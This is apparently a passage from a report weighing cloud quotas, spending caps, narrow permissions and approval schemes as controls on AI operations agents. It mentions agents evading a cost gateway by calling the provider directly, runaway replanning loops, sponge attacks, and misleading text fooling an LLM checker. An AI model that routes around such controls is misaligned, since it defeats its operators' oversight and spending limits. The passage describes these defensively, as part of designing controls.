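An operations agent needs extra capacity most when demand is unusual. If a refused request during a sale costs a shop $1,200 in lost orders, one such refusal every two years would cancel the savings from the 24-vCPU cap. The account holder should therefore keep the default quotas for the machine types and regions that the service uses, including the standby region, and check that they are high enough. Setting quotas for unrelated GPUs and regions to zero is still sensible. Instead of the cap, the account holder can use AWS's three-tier scheme for agent actions. Low-risk actions proceed automatically, medium-risk actions proceed while an operator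 is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. Adding machines to a live service fits the middle tier.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that follows this advice wouldn't let an agent scale a service its customers depend on. If a company does so anyway, a tight quota could stop the service from scaling and cause an outage.

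### Published guidance on quotas for agents

Official advice on agents covers permissions and budgets at length but contains much less about lowering cloud quotas. The most direct endorsement is a single sentence in Google Cloud's quota API guide, saying that customers can set a quota below the approved value "to add further guardrails". That sentence applies to any project, whether or not an agent operates it.

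*Appendix A* lists AWS's many recommendations for agent-based systems by title, and none of the titles under operations, security, reliability, performance or cost mentions lowering a service quota. The closest match is *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, which recommends three layers of budget. A limit on each cycle of the agent's reasoning catches a single loop, a limit on each task catches excess work on one request, and a daily limit catches persistent high use. AWS recommends running these checks before each call and outside the agent's control loop so that nobody can persuade the agent to skip them, and the same reasoning applies to a quota.

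AWS prefers slowing an agent down to stopping it, and recommends throttling for sustained high use and a hard cutoff for a single runaway session. A rate quota can work as a throttle, while an allocation quota is closer to a hard cutoff. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* also warns against limits so strict that agents fail to complete their tasks.

In its guidance on specialised agents, AWS also advises that a parent agent pass resource budgets down to the agents it creates. A project or account quota has the advantage of applying to all of those agents together, even if the parent passes nothing down.

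A quota addresses the danger in a scenario described by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, where a small flaw makes agents repeatedly replan and hand tasks to one another until they strain the system's resources. The agencies also describe "sponge attacks", in which an attacker makes a system use excessive computing power, memory or API calls. Their general advice is to give each agent as little privilege as possible. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, gives the same advice in *Agentic AI* (2025).

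No known published study measures how lowered quotas affect agent-operated accounts, either by comparing capped and uncapped accounts or by counting the runaways a cap stopped and the useful requests it refused. The case for a cap therefore depends on how quotas work and on a handful of incidents. An account holder can replace one guessed figure with a measured one by recording every quota refusal for a month and noting whether the agent needed the resource.

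### The case for spending caps

An account holder who fears a large bill could cap spending directly. In *Service Quotas*, AWS writes of its service for reviewing software designs and code that "quotas limit capacity but don't limit spending." Nambi argues that the problem is worse for AI services, where a five-word prompt can start complex and expensive operations, so a count of requests gives little idea of the cost.

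For the services that Google's spend caps cover, this argument is right. A spend cap is set in money and doesn't affect the customer's data or other services. Its main drawback is that it covers a whole month. A runaway agent could use up a $500 cap on the second day, and the block would then stop the agent's legitimate work until a person lifted it. Adding a rate quota would make the $500 last longer and give someone time to read the warnings that Google emails at 50 and 80 per cent.

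The argument fails for virtual machines, because Google's spend-cap preview excludes them and AWS's budget actions can come too late. InfoQ reports one practitioner's view that a budget action would have come only after the attackers had spent the full $14,000 that the agency lost to stolen keys. If Google extended its spend caps to Compute Engine and they worked within minutes there too, a tight processor quota would be much less useful. It would still stop an oversized machine from starting, without pausing the rest of the service.

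AWS's per-task budgets are another alternative. They act before the money is spent, but they apply at a gateway between the agent and its tools. An agent with ordinary cloud credentials could presumably bypass the gateway by calling the provider directly, and the quota would still apply to that call.

### The case for narrow permissions

The harms that most worry security staff often need no extra machines, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. Restricting an agent's permissions can prevent some of those harms where a quota can't, and it can also make a quota unnecessary. For example, an agent that only reads logs doesn't need permission to create machines, and once the account holder withdraws that permission, a processor cap adds little.

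According to Brandwine, Amazon combines fixed rules against destructive actions with a maximum set of privileges for each agent and narrower policies generated for each task. AWS's *Accelerating agentic AI innovation with Unified Operations* recommends permissions boundaries and service control policies for agents, and human confirmation of important actions that can't be undone.

If an account holder has time to set up only one control, narrow permissions are the better choice wherever the agent can reach valuable data. A quota is useful when the agent needs to create resources, because permissions don't limit how many it creates. The quota may be more valuable than narrow permissions in a sandbox where there is nothing to steal and the agent must create machines to do its job.

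### Whether caps train people to approve increases

If a cap often blocks an agent, staff will get frequent requests to raise it and may start approving them without reading them. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every agent action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". The cap would then interrupt work without protecting the company.

The best measurements come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one prompt in each session asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per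 cent after 50 or more prompts.

These results support the objection, with some reservations. Anthropic used them to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no bill to pay. The prompts also concerned coding commands, which can arrive dozens of times a day, while a well-chosen cap might produce one request a month. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans its agent presents but 3 per cent of permission prompts. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the gap suggests that people don't approve everything an agent proposes.

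An account holder can make a quota request more like a plan by making sure it includes the job, the number of vCPUs, the largest possible cost and the time when the cap will return to its old value. For example, a reviewer can assess "Raise the cap from 24 to 48 vCPUs until 6 p.m., at most $9.60." Without a price or an end time, the reviewer is more likely to approve the request without much thought.

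A person doesn't need to approve every routine increase. AWS allows for standing approvals if each one covers a specific command or resource and someone can audit and revoke it. It also recommends fixed rules for sorting requests by risk, because text that misleads the agent could also mislead a language model that checks the agent. Such rules work well for quotas because each request is a number. A script could grant any increase up to 48 vCPUs once a day, restore the old cap each night and send larger requests to a person.

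A careless approval does limited damage if it sets a finite value. Someone who approves 48 vCPUs without reading the request raises the 48-hour exposure from $57.60 to $115.20, still far below $2,400. The protection disappears if staff approve repeated increases and never lower the cap. After ten permanent increases of 24 vCPUs, the agent would have 264 vCPUs, more than the five machines in the DN42 case used.
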